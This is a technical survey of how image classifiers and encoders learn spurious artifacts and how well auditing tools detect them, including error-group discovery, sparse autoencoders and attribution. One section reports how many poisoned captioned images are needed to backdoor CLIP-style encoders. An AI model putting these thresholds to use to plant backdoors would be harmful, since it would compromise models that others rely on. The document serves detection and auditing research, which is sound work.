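where n is the number of evaluation images, a the share with the artifact, p the correlation strength and e the additional error rate on conflicting images. The table uses invented values of e for a task with two equally frequent classes.

| Correlation strength | Conflicting images | Additional error rate | Additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 5% | 2 |
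| 75% | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

At 60%, there are many conflicting images but only two additional errors, which would be hard to notice among 100 ordinary mistakes. At 99%, the network nearly always fails on the only conflicting image, but a mixture model can't estimate a group's average and spread from one image. PlaneSpot would give a group containing only this image a score of 1, while a group of 40 blurred pictures with ten errors would score 2.5. Detection can therefore be easiest at an intermediate correlation strength, which depends on how the network's reliance grows with correlation.

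When the correlation strength is 100%, every image with the artifact belongs to the same class, so a network can rely completely on the artifact and still classify all of those images correctly. Images without the artifact may not reveal the problem either, as with Bacha and George's dogs. Raising the injection rate doesn't help error-group discovery unless the artifact becomes so common that the network starts to fail on images without it. The experiments with one to 100 planted images all used a correlation strength of 100%, so an evaluation set with the same correlation would contain no errors caused by the artifact.

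A larger evaluation set helps if the correlation is imperfect. In the example with 99% correlation, an auditor would need about 20,000 images to expect ten conflicting ones. If only 0.2% of images carried the artifact, the auditor would need about 500,000.

Training images are a poor substitute for evaluation images because the network may have memorised them. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) therefore uses images that the network has not seen. It looks for features shared by images of different classes that receive the same prediction, so it also needs misclassified images. It returns directions in the network's activations, which someone would still have to interpret.

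### Domino at different correlation strengths

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained network and one or more known error groups. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each error group was a rare subclass, had many wrong labels, or arose from a correlation between the label and another attribute.

The correlation cases use images selected so that the Pearson correlation lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If both classes are equally frequent and half the images have the attribute, this corresponds to a correlation strength between 60% and 90%. The tests therefore leave out near-perfect correlations, where few or no conflicting images remain.

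The actual correlations may have been weaker than stated. The sampling formula in the paper's appendix uses μ(1 − μ) as the standard deviation of a yes-or-no attribute with average μ, but μ(1 − μ) is the variance. If the code follows the printed formula, the correlations were at most a quarter of the stated values, or 0.05 to 0.2. But the code may well take the missing square root.

The tests of Domino included only trained networks whose accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on the known group than elsewhere. Weak correlations that a network ignored therefore do not count as failures of Domino. This is reasonable for a tool that looks for errors, but the success rates apply only to networks that already fail noticeably.

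The evaluation measures success by *precision-at-10*, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known error group. It uses the best-matching group returned, which an auditor could not identify without already knowing the error group. By this measure, Domino found the known group in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs with a correlation, Domino ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases in 41% of cases and in the top ten in 55%.

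Eyuboglu and colleagues describe discovery as "particularly difficult" when the strength is low, but they say this about all three types of error group together and do not give a success rate for each correlation strength. The difficulty is probably greater than precision-at-10 suggests, because random selection scores higher on this measure when the correlation is weak. In the balanced case, about 40% of images conflict at a Pearson correlation of 0.2, so ten random images would include about four conflicting ones on average, compared with about one at 0.8.

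Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated networks with fixed error rates. For photographs, the simulated networks misclassified 60% of images inside the known group and 25% outside it, whatever the correlation strength. Comparing results across correlation strengths would show whether weak correlations are harder to discover even when the error rates stay the same.

For correlations in photographs, a much simpler method, grouping images by true label and prediction, beat Domino's mixture model. All landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, for example, form one group. Suppose the correlation strength is 90% and the network is right on 95% of images that follow the correlation but only 50% of those that conflict with it. The conflicting images then make up 10% of the data but 53% of the mistakes, so someone who looks through the misclassified landbirds will see many with water in the background.

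### PlaneSpot's benchmark

Plumb and colleagues wanted to count false discoveries as well as successes, which requires knowing every error group in a network. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained 100 networks to recognise whether a square was present. They gave each network one to three error groups, such as images that also contained a striped circle on a grey background, by mislabelling the matching training images. The networks got nearly every image in these groups wrong and about 99% of the others right.

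In the table, a method has found a group if it puts at least 80% of the group's images in clusters that each draw at least 80% of their images from that group. A false discovery is a cluster that matches no known group. Plumb and colleagues lowered both cut-offs to 50% in their additional tests on everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

| Method | Groups found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Groups found, photographs |
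|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the more lenient cut-offs, every method found far fewer groups in photographs. Some of the networks trained on photographs had not learned the intended groups, and the table excludes them. False discoveries could not be counted for photographs because networks trained on them also have unknown error groups.

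The false-discovery rates for shapes look low, but they exclude networks for which a method found nothing. Every network had at least one error group, so the benchmark does not measure how often a method reports an error group in a network that has none.

All four methods did worse when a network had more error groups, often because they merged several groups into one. Every method except Spotlight was also less likely to find groups defined by more features, which occur in fewer images. All four had more trouble with groups that depended on whether the square was above or below the centre of the image. Methods that used the audited network's own activations were less sensitive to the type of feature than those that used another network's embeddings.

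The benchmark doesn't vary correlation strength. Mislabelling produces much clearer errors than a weak correlation does, since the network fails on almost every image in the mislabelled group. The results therefore show that rare groups are hard to find even under favourable conditions.

### FACTS on NICO++

Yenamandra and colleagues varied correlation strength, using the NICO++ photographs from the experiment in which a network could learn a context from ten images. They combined the classes into six broader ones, such as birds and mammals, and paired each with one of six contexts, such as birds with grass. The paired class made up on average 75%, 90% or 95% of the training images in each context. The other 30 combinations of class and context, such as birds on rocks and mammals in water, were the conflicting groups.

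The methods learned their groups from validation images with the same correlation as the training data. The precision figures come from a balanced test set with 50 images of each combination. The average number of validation images per conflicting group is estimated from the dataset sizes.

| Correlation strength | Validation images per conflicting group | Failure Directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
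| 75% | about 16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 90% | about 7 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 3 or 4 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Choosing images at random from the right class would give a precision of 0.17. Failure Directions, an earlier method that looks for a single pattern of errors per class, barely exceeds this because each class has five conflicting groups.

FACTS improves slightly as the correlation gets stronger, even though the number of conflicting validation images falls. But the balanced test set always contains enough conflicting images to fill the top ten. If an auditor had only the validation images at 95% correlation, even a perfect method could place at most three or four correct images in the top ten for a typical group.

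By another measure, detection gets worse as the correlation strengthens. The first stage of FACTS ranks images by how little probability the second network gives to the correct class, which should put conflicting images first. The average precision of this ranking, where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.41 at a correlation of 90% to 0.31 at 95%. A random ranking would score about 0.09 and 0.04, so FACTS beats chance by a larger factor at 95%, but the user has to look through more irrelevant images.

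The number of conflicting groups had a much larger effect. At a correlation strength of 95%, Domino's precision was 0.27 on NICO++ but 1.0 on Waterbirds, which has only two conflicting groups. FACTS also reached 1.0 on Waterbirds. Yenamandra and colleagues tested no correlation strengths below 75%, so their results do not show how weak a correlation FACTS can find.

### Does strengthening reliance lower the detection threshold?

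FACTS uses weight decay to make a network rely more on the correlation. Yenamandra and colleagues trained networks with several strengths of weight decay and chose the one whose probability for the correct label varied most within each class. At a correlation of 95%, its training accuracy was 23 percentage points higher on images that agreed with the correlation than on images that conflicted with it. The difference for a standard network was only 0.1 points, because it had fitted nearly all its training images. On validation images, standard networks also did worse on conflicting images, and the gap grew as the correlation became stronger.

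The later search depends heavily on this step. When Yenamandra and colleagues used a standard network's output scores instead, precision at 95% fell from 0.62 to 0.36. Precision was 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone, so the standard network's scores didn't help.

Strengthening reliance therefore makes a correlation in the data easier to find, but it also changes the network being examined. Yenamandra and colleagues show photographs that the original network classified correctly and the strengthened one misclassified. Attribution maps for these photographs highlighted the object for the original network and the context for the strengthened one, though earlier sections gave reasons to distrust such maps. Because the original network made no error on these photographs, they do not show that it relied on the context.

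An auditor could use FACTS to find suspect groups and then test the original network on each one. Without that test, FACTS might raise a false alarm by reporting an artifact that the original network doesn't rely on. The published precision does not measure how often this happens, because it compares the results with known combinations of class and context, not with the original network's errors. To find out, researchers would have to measure reliance in the original network at several correlation strengths and run FACTS with and without its first step.

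The first step could also hide rare artifacts. In the linear model described earlier, weight decay increases reliance on frequent artifacts but reduces reliance on rare ones, so a patch on 0.2% of images might influence the strengthened network less than the original. These tests cover only frequent artifacts, because every NICO++ image has a context and every Waterbirds image has a background.

### What people conclude from an error group

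Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could turn error groups into correct descriptions. They showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 students with some experience in machine learning. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the network's mistakes. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly. Johnson and colleagues then looked for images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class overall.

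Johnson and colleagues found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, which used invented error groups instead of natural ones. Johnson and colleagues searched for matching images with CLIP, which may have favoured Domino because it also uses CLIP to form its groups.

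Even groups that looked consistent could mislead participants. The number of photographs that fitted a participant's description barely correlated with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot groups overall.

Error-group discovery can mislead users because it selects for errors. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% produces a consistent group in which every prediction is wrong, and the user concludes that people in the picture confuse the network. Testing the network on a fresh sample of pictures of zebras with people would reveal the mistake.

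Participants also disagreed about what they saw. The three people who saw each Domino or PlaneSpot group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups and three different descriptions for 30%. The study used the network's natural errors, so it did not measure how often people would recognise a planted artifact.

### Searching in words instead of errors

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) generates new pictures, so it doesn't need conflicting evaluation images. It uses only the audited network's output probabilities. An image generator makes a picture from a general description such as "a picture of a bird", the network classifies the picture, and a language model revises the description to raise the probability of a chosen class. This cycle repeats up to 1,000 times.

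To look for artifacts, UNBOX uses another model to describe the generated pictures that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, then counts which features come up most often. On Waterbirds, these included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The method can suggest an artifact even if it is perfectly correlated with the class, because it does not need a natural image in which one appears without the other.

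Carnemolla and colleagues tested this use of UNBOX on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, each of which has a single correlation strength. They measured success indirectly, by using the descriptions to sort the training images into groups and retraining a network to do well on every group. The retrained network's accuracy on the worst group was 88.6% for Waterbirds and 90.0% for CelebA. They also compared UNBOX with DEXTER and LADDER, two other methods that produce descriptions, on the same datasets. These accuracies do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and measuring the false-alarm rate would require networks trained without the correlation.

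The search also favours whatever raises the class probability most. If a weakly correlated artifact adds only a few percentage points, the language model may raise the probability more by improving the picture of the bird. UNBOX also needs an artifact that the image generator can draw and the other models can name. Water is easy to draw and name, but a faint scanner pattern is much harder.

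## Planted artifacts in image encoders and sparse dictionaries

An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding and has no classes of its own, but other people may later train classifiers on these embeddings for tasks its makers never considered. CLIP's contrastive training matches pictures with their captions, so an artifact in its training data correlates with words in captions instead of a class label. Other encoders learn without text by matching two altered versions of the same picture, and any mark that survives the alterations helps them match the two.

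Users commonly classify pictures with an encoder like CLIP in two ways. In *zero-shot* classification, they compare a picture's embedding with the embeddings of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and pick the closest. Alternatively, they train a linear classifier on embeddings of labelled pictures.

An encoder *represents* an artifact if a simple classifier can tell from the embeddings whether the artifact is present, but later predictions may not rely on it. A good encoder represents many things that are irrelevant to a given task, and a later classifier can ignore them. The same encoder may therefore cause problems in one task but not in another.

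### Planted images in contrastive training

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to measure how often an artifact must appear for a CLIP-style encoder to learn it. They trained encoders on three million captioned web images, a few of which carried a small patch and a caption naming an unrelated target class. With 300 such images, or 0.01% of the dataset, adding the patch to a picture caused it to be classified as the target class 50% of the time in zero-shot classification among 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not drop significantly.

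Adding the patch to two unrelated pictures also raised the similarity of their embeddings, normally about 0.1, to 0.78. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), an overview of later work, treats this change in the embeddings as the main difference from backdoors in supervised learning, which mostly move the boundary between classes.

Zero-shot classification sometimes relied on the patch when a linear classifier on the same encoder did not. Carlini and Terzis do not explain why. One possible reason is that training had moved patched pictures towards the target captions, which zero-shot classification uses directly, while the linear classifier learned its classes from ordinary pictures.

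Another experiment tested whether planted copies could change the encoder's answer for one particular picture. Three copies among three million images succeeded in 40% of the trained models. With 15 copies among 15 million images, the fraction was the same but the success rate was 20%, so neither the number of copies nor their fraction alone explains the results. The experiment measures memorisation of a single picture, so it doesn't give a learning threshold for an artifact.

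Dataset content may account for part of the difference. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which planted misleading captions, also needed more examples on the larger dataset and attributes this to noisier captions. When the researchers enlarged a dataset and kept the planted fraction constant, success rose quickly once the dataset contained enough planted examples, then levelled off. This suggests the number of planted examples matters more than the fraction, as in the language-model experiments, although a larger dataset also means more training steps.

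*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) contrasts the 0.01% for CLIP with the 1% to 10% that attacks on supervised networks generally need. The difference is much smaller in absolute numbers, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images and 0.01% of three million is 300. Much of the apparent fragility of contrastive encoders may therefore come from the size of their datasets. Large datasets do make detection harder, because 300 images among three million are much harder to find than 500 among 50,000.

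Newer experiments report success rates but few thresholds. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) used visible concepts such as "airplane" as the trigger instead of a patch. On CIFAR-10, the attack using "airplane" succeeded every time at all ten poisoning rates from 1% down to 0.1%, so the threshold must be below 0.1%, or about 50 images. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the trigger is a word in the accompanying text. On a fashion dataset, success rose from almost 0% to almost 100% as the number of planted examples went from 0 to 1,532. On a medical dataset, 10 planted examples produced the same rise.

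### Clever Hans effects without labels

Encoders also learn artifacts that nobody planted. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024) searched for them with BiLRP, an attribution method that shows which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. The auditor therefore needs neither labels nor a downstream task.

When Kauffmann and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of two garbage truck pictures, BiLRP traced the similarity to a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, CLIP and two encoders trained without text, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to recognise types of truck and fish. They tested the truck classifiers with a logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers on a rebalanced set of pictures that all contained people.

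| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy from the logo. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps with this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to match two crops of the same picture, which is easier using whatever is in the centre, often a person. Removing the feature maps that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy with the logo back up to 85.0%.

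Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the training method. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because CLIP also trained on different data. But if they are right, an artifact's rate and correlation in the training data don't determine whether an encoder amplifies it. In that case, a learning threshold measured for one training objective may also be very inaccurate for another.

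The data used to train a classifier on an encoder's output also matter. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. All 272 positive training images came from one online collection, which supplied only 168 of the 2,720 negative ones. As a result, 62% of the training images from that collection were positive, compared with 9% of all training images. Using BiLRP, they found that the encoder matched positive X-rays by their written annotations. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but it wrongly labeled 40% of the negative images from that collection as positive.

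That figure is based on ten mistakes among 25 test images. Kauffmann and colleagues don't report testing the X-rays with the annotations removed, so the link to the text depends on attribution maps. The evidence for the truck logo is better because they changed the logo.

### Camera traces

Some natural artifacts are invisible to people. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, and Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, show that encoders pick these up. They measure representation and reliance separately:

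- *Representation:* a linear classifier tries to read the processing of a picture, such as its JPEG compression, from the embedding.
- *Distraction:* the picture gets the label of its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures. The researchers compare accuracy when only pictures of the right class share its processing with accuracy when only pictures of other classes do. The difference is a measure of reliance.

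The table shows both measures for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Guessing would identify the JPEG setting 17% of the time and the resizing 33%. The stronger augmentations are random blur, colour changes and conversion to grey during training. The added layer is linear, and the researchers trained it to hide JPEG settings in the finished embeddings.

| Network | JPEG setting read | Resizing read | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by resizing |
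|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Stronger augmentations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

With both changes, a classifier could still identify the resizing from the embeddings well above chance, but the resizing hardly affected the network's predictions any more. An auditor who checked only whether the embeddings contained a trace of the resizing would flag a network that barely relies on it.

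Stojnić and colleagues also planted a correlation between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes. They defined 22 settings, assigned one to each class and recompressed every image. They made seven versions of the dataset, in which 0% to 100% of the images got their class's setting and the rest got a random one. As the share with their class's setting rose, JPEG settings became easier to read from the embeddings and interfered more with the predictions. Weak correlations did not noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

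These percentages are not correlation strengths in the sense used so far. With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each setting. Even when every image has the setting of its class, an image with a given setting has only about a 2% chance of belonging to any one of those classes, compared with a base rate of 0.1%. An artifact can evidently have a large effect even if it only narrows down the possible classes.

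The experiment does not give a learning threshold. With no planted correlation, JPEG settings were close to unreadable, and harder to read than in a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence of a weak natural correlation in ImageNet. But recompressing images at random is also an augmentation that teaches a network to ignore compression, which could explain some of the difference.

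The effect was stronger when all images in some classes followed their class's fixed setting than when only some images in every class did. Planting the JPEG correlation also made resizing and camera make easier to read, so the network seems to have learned to attend to fine pixel traces in general.

To study encoders that learn from captions, Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million web images in which camera settings correlated with caption topics to different degrees. Cramér's V, which measures this association from 0 to 1, was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. Camera type interfered with the encoder most in the set with the strongest association, and usually least in the set with the weakest. There was no such clear pattern in how easily a classifier could read the camera settings.

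### From a dictionary to a named artifact

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to search an encoder without choosing a later task. It approximates each of the encoder's internal activation vectors x as

x ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each n is a learned direction of length 1 and each f says how strongly that direction, or *unit*, is active. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations, or allows only a fixed number of units to be active at once. To get from the dictionary to an artifact, an auditor would:

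1. train the dictionary on the encoder's activations for a large set of images;
2. find a unit that responds to the artifact;
3. rank the units by their effect on the task, so that this one comes up for inspection;
4. label the unit from the images that activate it most;
5. verify the label by removing the unit and checking whether the predictions change.

A low rate can cause failure at every step. For the first, a simple calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how. Suppose the artifact adds a vector of length s to a share q of the activations, at right angles to everything else, and the penalty is λ times the total activation. Giving the artifact its own unit then lowers the average training loss by

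q(s − λ/2)²

if s is greater than λ/2, and by nothing otherwise. An artifact that is too faint gets no unit at any rate. A strong one has to compete with other features for a limited number of units. If s − λ/2 is 10, an artifact on 0.01% of the activations is worth as much as a feature with a value of 1 on 1% of them.

A mark can appear in a much smaller share of activations than of images. Vision transformers divide a picture into small squares and compute a separate activation vector for each. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained dictionaries for CLIP on the vectors from four randomly chosen squares of each ImageNet image. One of their encoders uses 196 squares, so a mark that fills a single square has a 2% chance of entering the dictionary's data. If 0.01% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images carried the mark, the dictionary would get two or three examples of it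 per pass. They took the vectors from the final layer, where information about the mark may have spread to other squares, which would raise the chance of including it.

Such a unit would also fire so rarely that the training procedure might treat it as dead. Ro and colleagues, like many others, train units that have not fired for a certain number of steps to reconstruct whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs badly. This could help the dictionary form a unit for a rare artifact, or it could overwrite one that had started to form.

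### Ranking, labelling and removing a rare unit

If the auditor ranks units by their average effect on predictions, a rare unit ranks low, just as a rare artifact does with average relevance. The auditor can avoid this by switching the unit on in every image. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set a unit to a fixed high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 units in one layer, 1,322 had a clear effect. This score doesn't depend on how often a unit is naturally active, but it also doesn't distinguish artifacts from proper features. For example, one of the strongest units made CLIP answer "dragon".

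A unit's label depends on the images available for labelling it. If only three of them carry the artifact, the rest of the unit's top images will show something else. A Clever Hans artifact is hard to label even when many images carry it. If a square occurs only on dogs, the top images of a unit that responds to it will all show dogs, and a person or a language model may well label the unit "dog". Ro and colleagues point out that a unit labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or just to the texture of its fur.

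Their own measure could help here. They shift the picture by one square and check whether the unit's activity stays on the same content. If the unit responds to a small mark, its activity should stay on the mark, while the activity of a unit that gathers information from the whole picture tends to move unpredictably. They have not tested the measure on artifacts, and it would not help with a camera trace, which covers the whole picture and is invisible in the top images.

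Removing the unit can test whether the encoder relies on the artifact, but only on pictures where the unit is active. On a clean test set, removing a unit for a corner patch changes almost nothing, whether or not the encoder has learned to use the patch. The artifact may also be spread over several units or partly contained in the dictionary's reconstruction error, so predictions may still rely on it after the removal.

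### The encoder's data and the dictionary's data

An artifact can appear at different rates in the images used to train the encoder and those used to train the dictionary. Its rate in the encoder's training images influences whether the encoder associates it with a caption or class, while its rate in the dictionary's training images influences whether it gets a unit. Dictionaries for CLIP are often trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. A watermark that is common on the web but absent from ImageNet could therefore affect CLIP's predictions without having a unit in the dictionary.

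Conversely, a watermark on a tenth of the dictionary's images will probably get a unit even if the encoder never saw it in training, because a general encoder represents many visible patterns that are of no particular use to it. Finding a unit is therefore weak evidence about what the encoder has learned.

An auditor who can choose the dictionary's training images can make the artifact more common among them. Joseph and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries directly on CelebA and Waterbirds to get more units relevant to those tasks. For an unknown artifact, the closest equivalent is to train the dictionary on the suspect dataset, if it is available.

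The dictionary must also match the current version of the encoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the original CLIP and then fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet. The share of variance the dictionary failed to explain rose from 0.22 to 1.28, worse than a constant guess, and only 19% of the active units stayed the same. A dictionary trained before fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to reveal an artifact that the encoder picks up during fine-tuning. Penalising changes to the embeddings during fine-tuning kept the unexplained share at 0.23.

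### Waterbirds, CelebA and written words

Joseph and colleagues used their dictionaries to remove known artifacts from CLIP. They selected every unit whose average activity was higher on training images with the artifact than on those without it, by more than a chosen margin. This method requires a label for the artifact on each image, so it tests whether the dictionary isolates an artifact, but not whether an auditor could discover it.

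The selected units looked right. Their top images showed blond hair for CelebA, land or water for Waterbirds, and pictures with writing on them for *typographic attacks*, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP. Removing the units had mixed results:

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: recognise gender, artifact is blond hair | Worst-group accuracy | 77.8% | 81.1% |
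| Waterbirds: recognise bird type, artifact is background | Worst-group accuracy | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Typographic attacks, first test set | Accuracy | 66% | 72% |
| Typographic attacks, second test set | Accuracy | 63% | 67% |
| Typographic attacks, third test set | Accuracy | 54% | 79% |

The first two rows give results for the best of twelve layers. The printed percentages fit a CelebA group of 180 pictures. If that is the group's size, the improvement is six pictures, and could partly be due to choosing the best layer. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy in the worst group reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, where the background clearly still had a large influence.

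Written words were much easier to remove. Removing 495 of the 49,152 units was enough, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. An auditor who inspected and removed units one at a time might have concluded that writing hardly matters, because each of the 495 may contribute only a little.

### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units predict what the later layers of a vision transformer will compute. Its weights show how strongly each unit s can influence a later unit t. Chen and colleagues multiply this raw weight w by the share of cases in which both units are active:

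edge strength = P(s and t both active) · w.

The edges form a *concept circuit*. Disabling the ten concepts with the strongest edges for each of 50 ImageNet classes reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, while disabling randomly chosen concepts did not reduce it.

The method for finding artifacts starts with the unit that most influences a class, then looks for earlier units that have a strong edge to it but are seldom active at the same time in pictures of that class. A proper feature of a freight car should appear in most pictures of freight cars, whereas graffiti appears in few. The pictures come from three datasets to reduce the effect of any one dataset's peculiarities. In an ImageNet classifier, the method picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had also found.

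Clustering of attribution maps also aims to find artifacts without domain knowledge, though Chen and colleagues believe their work is the first with that aim. A person still has to look at the images to work out what each unit means. Chen and colleagues show only these two classes and do not report how often the method flags a proper feature.

The edge formula suggests that the method works only within a range of rates. If an artifact's unit and the class unit are active together in 0.1% of cases, the raw weight between them must be 1,000 times as large to produce an edge as strong as one between units that are always active together. The method would therefore tend to miss very rare artifacts. An artifact on nearly every picture of the class would look like a proper feature, unless the added datasets contained enough pictures without it.

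Chen and colleagues also removed the background from CLIP's predictions on Waterbirds, this time using labels for land and water. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder of the same size. Accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. They do not report accuracy for the two groups over water. Part of the gain could come from a general shift towards the answer "waterbird", which would also cause more mistakes on landbirds over water.

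The starting value of 48% is about twice the 22% that Joseph and colleagues report for their worst group, although both studies used the same CLIP encoder. Chen and colleagues had trained a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings. The difference is another sign that reliance depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

None of these dictionary studies planted an artifact at several rates. Joseph and colleagues tested removal with the artifact already labelled, and Chen and colleagues tested ranking on natural artifacts of unknown frequency. Neither study tested how rare an artifact can be and still get its own unit, or whether someone unaware of the artifact would label that unit correctly. Encoders trained with 150, 300 and 1,500 planted images, like those of Carlini and Terzis, would suit this test. Researchers would train several dictionaries for each encoder, using images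 with different rates of the patch. They would also run the same search on encoders that had never seen the patch.

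## Measurements of learning and detection on the same models

The gap is measured as the ratio of the detection threshold to the learning threshold. At a ratio of 20, an artifact must be 20 times as frequent for a tool to find it as for a network to learn it. A ratio below 1 means tools can find the artifact at a lower frequency than networks need to learn it. The ratio is meaningful only if both thresholds are measured on the same networks, with the same artifact at the same rates.

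When the rates come from separate papers, the gap between learning and detection depends heavily on which papers are compared. On MNIST, three images with strong noise, about 0.05% of a class, could be enough to shift the probabilities that Yang and colleagues' networks output. Anders and colleagues found coloured digits by clustering when 20% of a class was coloured. The second rate is 400 times the first, but noise over the whole image is a different artifact from colour, and a shift of 0.1 in probability is much easier to produce than a visibly separate cluster. Anders and colleagues also tested only the 20% rate, so clustering might have worked at 2% as well.

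### Dogs, ships and a coloured square

Bacha and George measured learning and localisation on the same networks in their experiment with patched dogs, described in the first section. For each of the 17 proportions of patched dogs, they recorded the network's accuracy on all test images, on dogs without the square, and on ships with the square.

Their method, *training feature attribution*, looks for the cause of a prediction in the training images. For one test image it works as follows:

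1. Compute the gradient of the network's error on the test image with respect to all its weights. Do the same for every training image.
2. Compare the directions of the two gradients by their cosine. If the cosine is positive, a training step on that training image also reduces the error on the test image. If it is negative, the step increases the error, and Bacha and George call the training image harmful.
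3. For the most harmful training images, calculate how much the cosine would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result is a map of the training image, not of the test image.

Training on a patched dog image strengthens the link between the square and the answer "dog", which makes the network worse at classifying a patched ship image. The map should therefore mark the square.

Bacha and George first checked the maps on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They took a helpful training image, kept the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained for one more step. The error on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

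In the sweep, Bacha and George took five patched ships for each network, found the ten most harmful training images and measured what share of the top 10% of pixels lay inside the square. As the proportion of patched dogs rose, the networks misclassified more patched ships, and more of the top pixels lay inside the square. Bacha and George describe these trends in words but report no accuracy for any of the 17 proportions and no proportion at which the method begins to locate the square, so the sweep gives no threshold for learning or detection.

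### What the rising curve can mean

Part of the rise in localisation could occur even if the method chose training images without regard to the square. Ten randomly chosen dog images include an average of 0.5 with the square when 5% of dog images have it, and 8.5 when 85% do. If the maps highlight any conspicuous square, as the maps tested by Clark and colleagues highlighted watermarks, choosing more images with the square will put more top pixels inside it. Researchers could measure how much of the rise has this cause by training networks with squares on the same share of all three classes.

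The measure's upper limit also depends on the size of the square, and the paper does not state that size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% are about 102. A square of four by four pixels could contain at most 16% of those, and one of eight by eight at most 63%. If the maps were random, the squares would contain about 1.6% and 6.3%. A value of 15% would therefore be close to the maximum for the small square but far below it for the large one.

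The choice of test images makes detection much easier, because an auditor who doesn't suspect the artifact would have no images of patched ships. The researchers also know the square's position, so they know where to count pixels. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) introduced a similar method for text and tested it mainly on artifacts that earlier research had reported, which gave users some of the same help. In its small user study, combining the two kinds of attribution helped people find artifacts more than either kind did alone.

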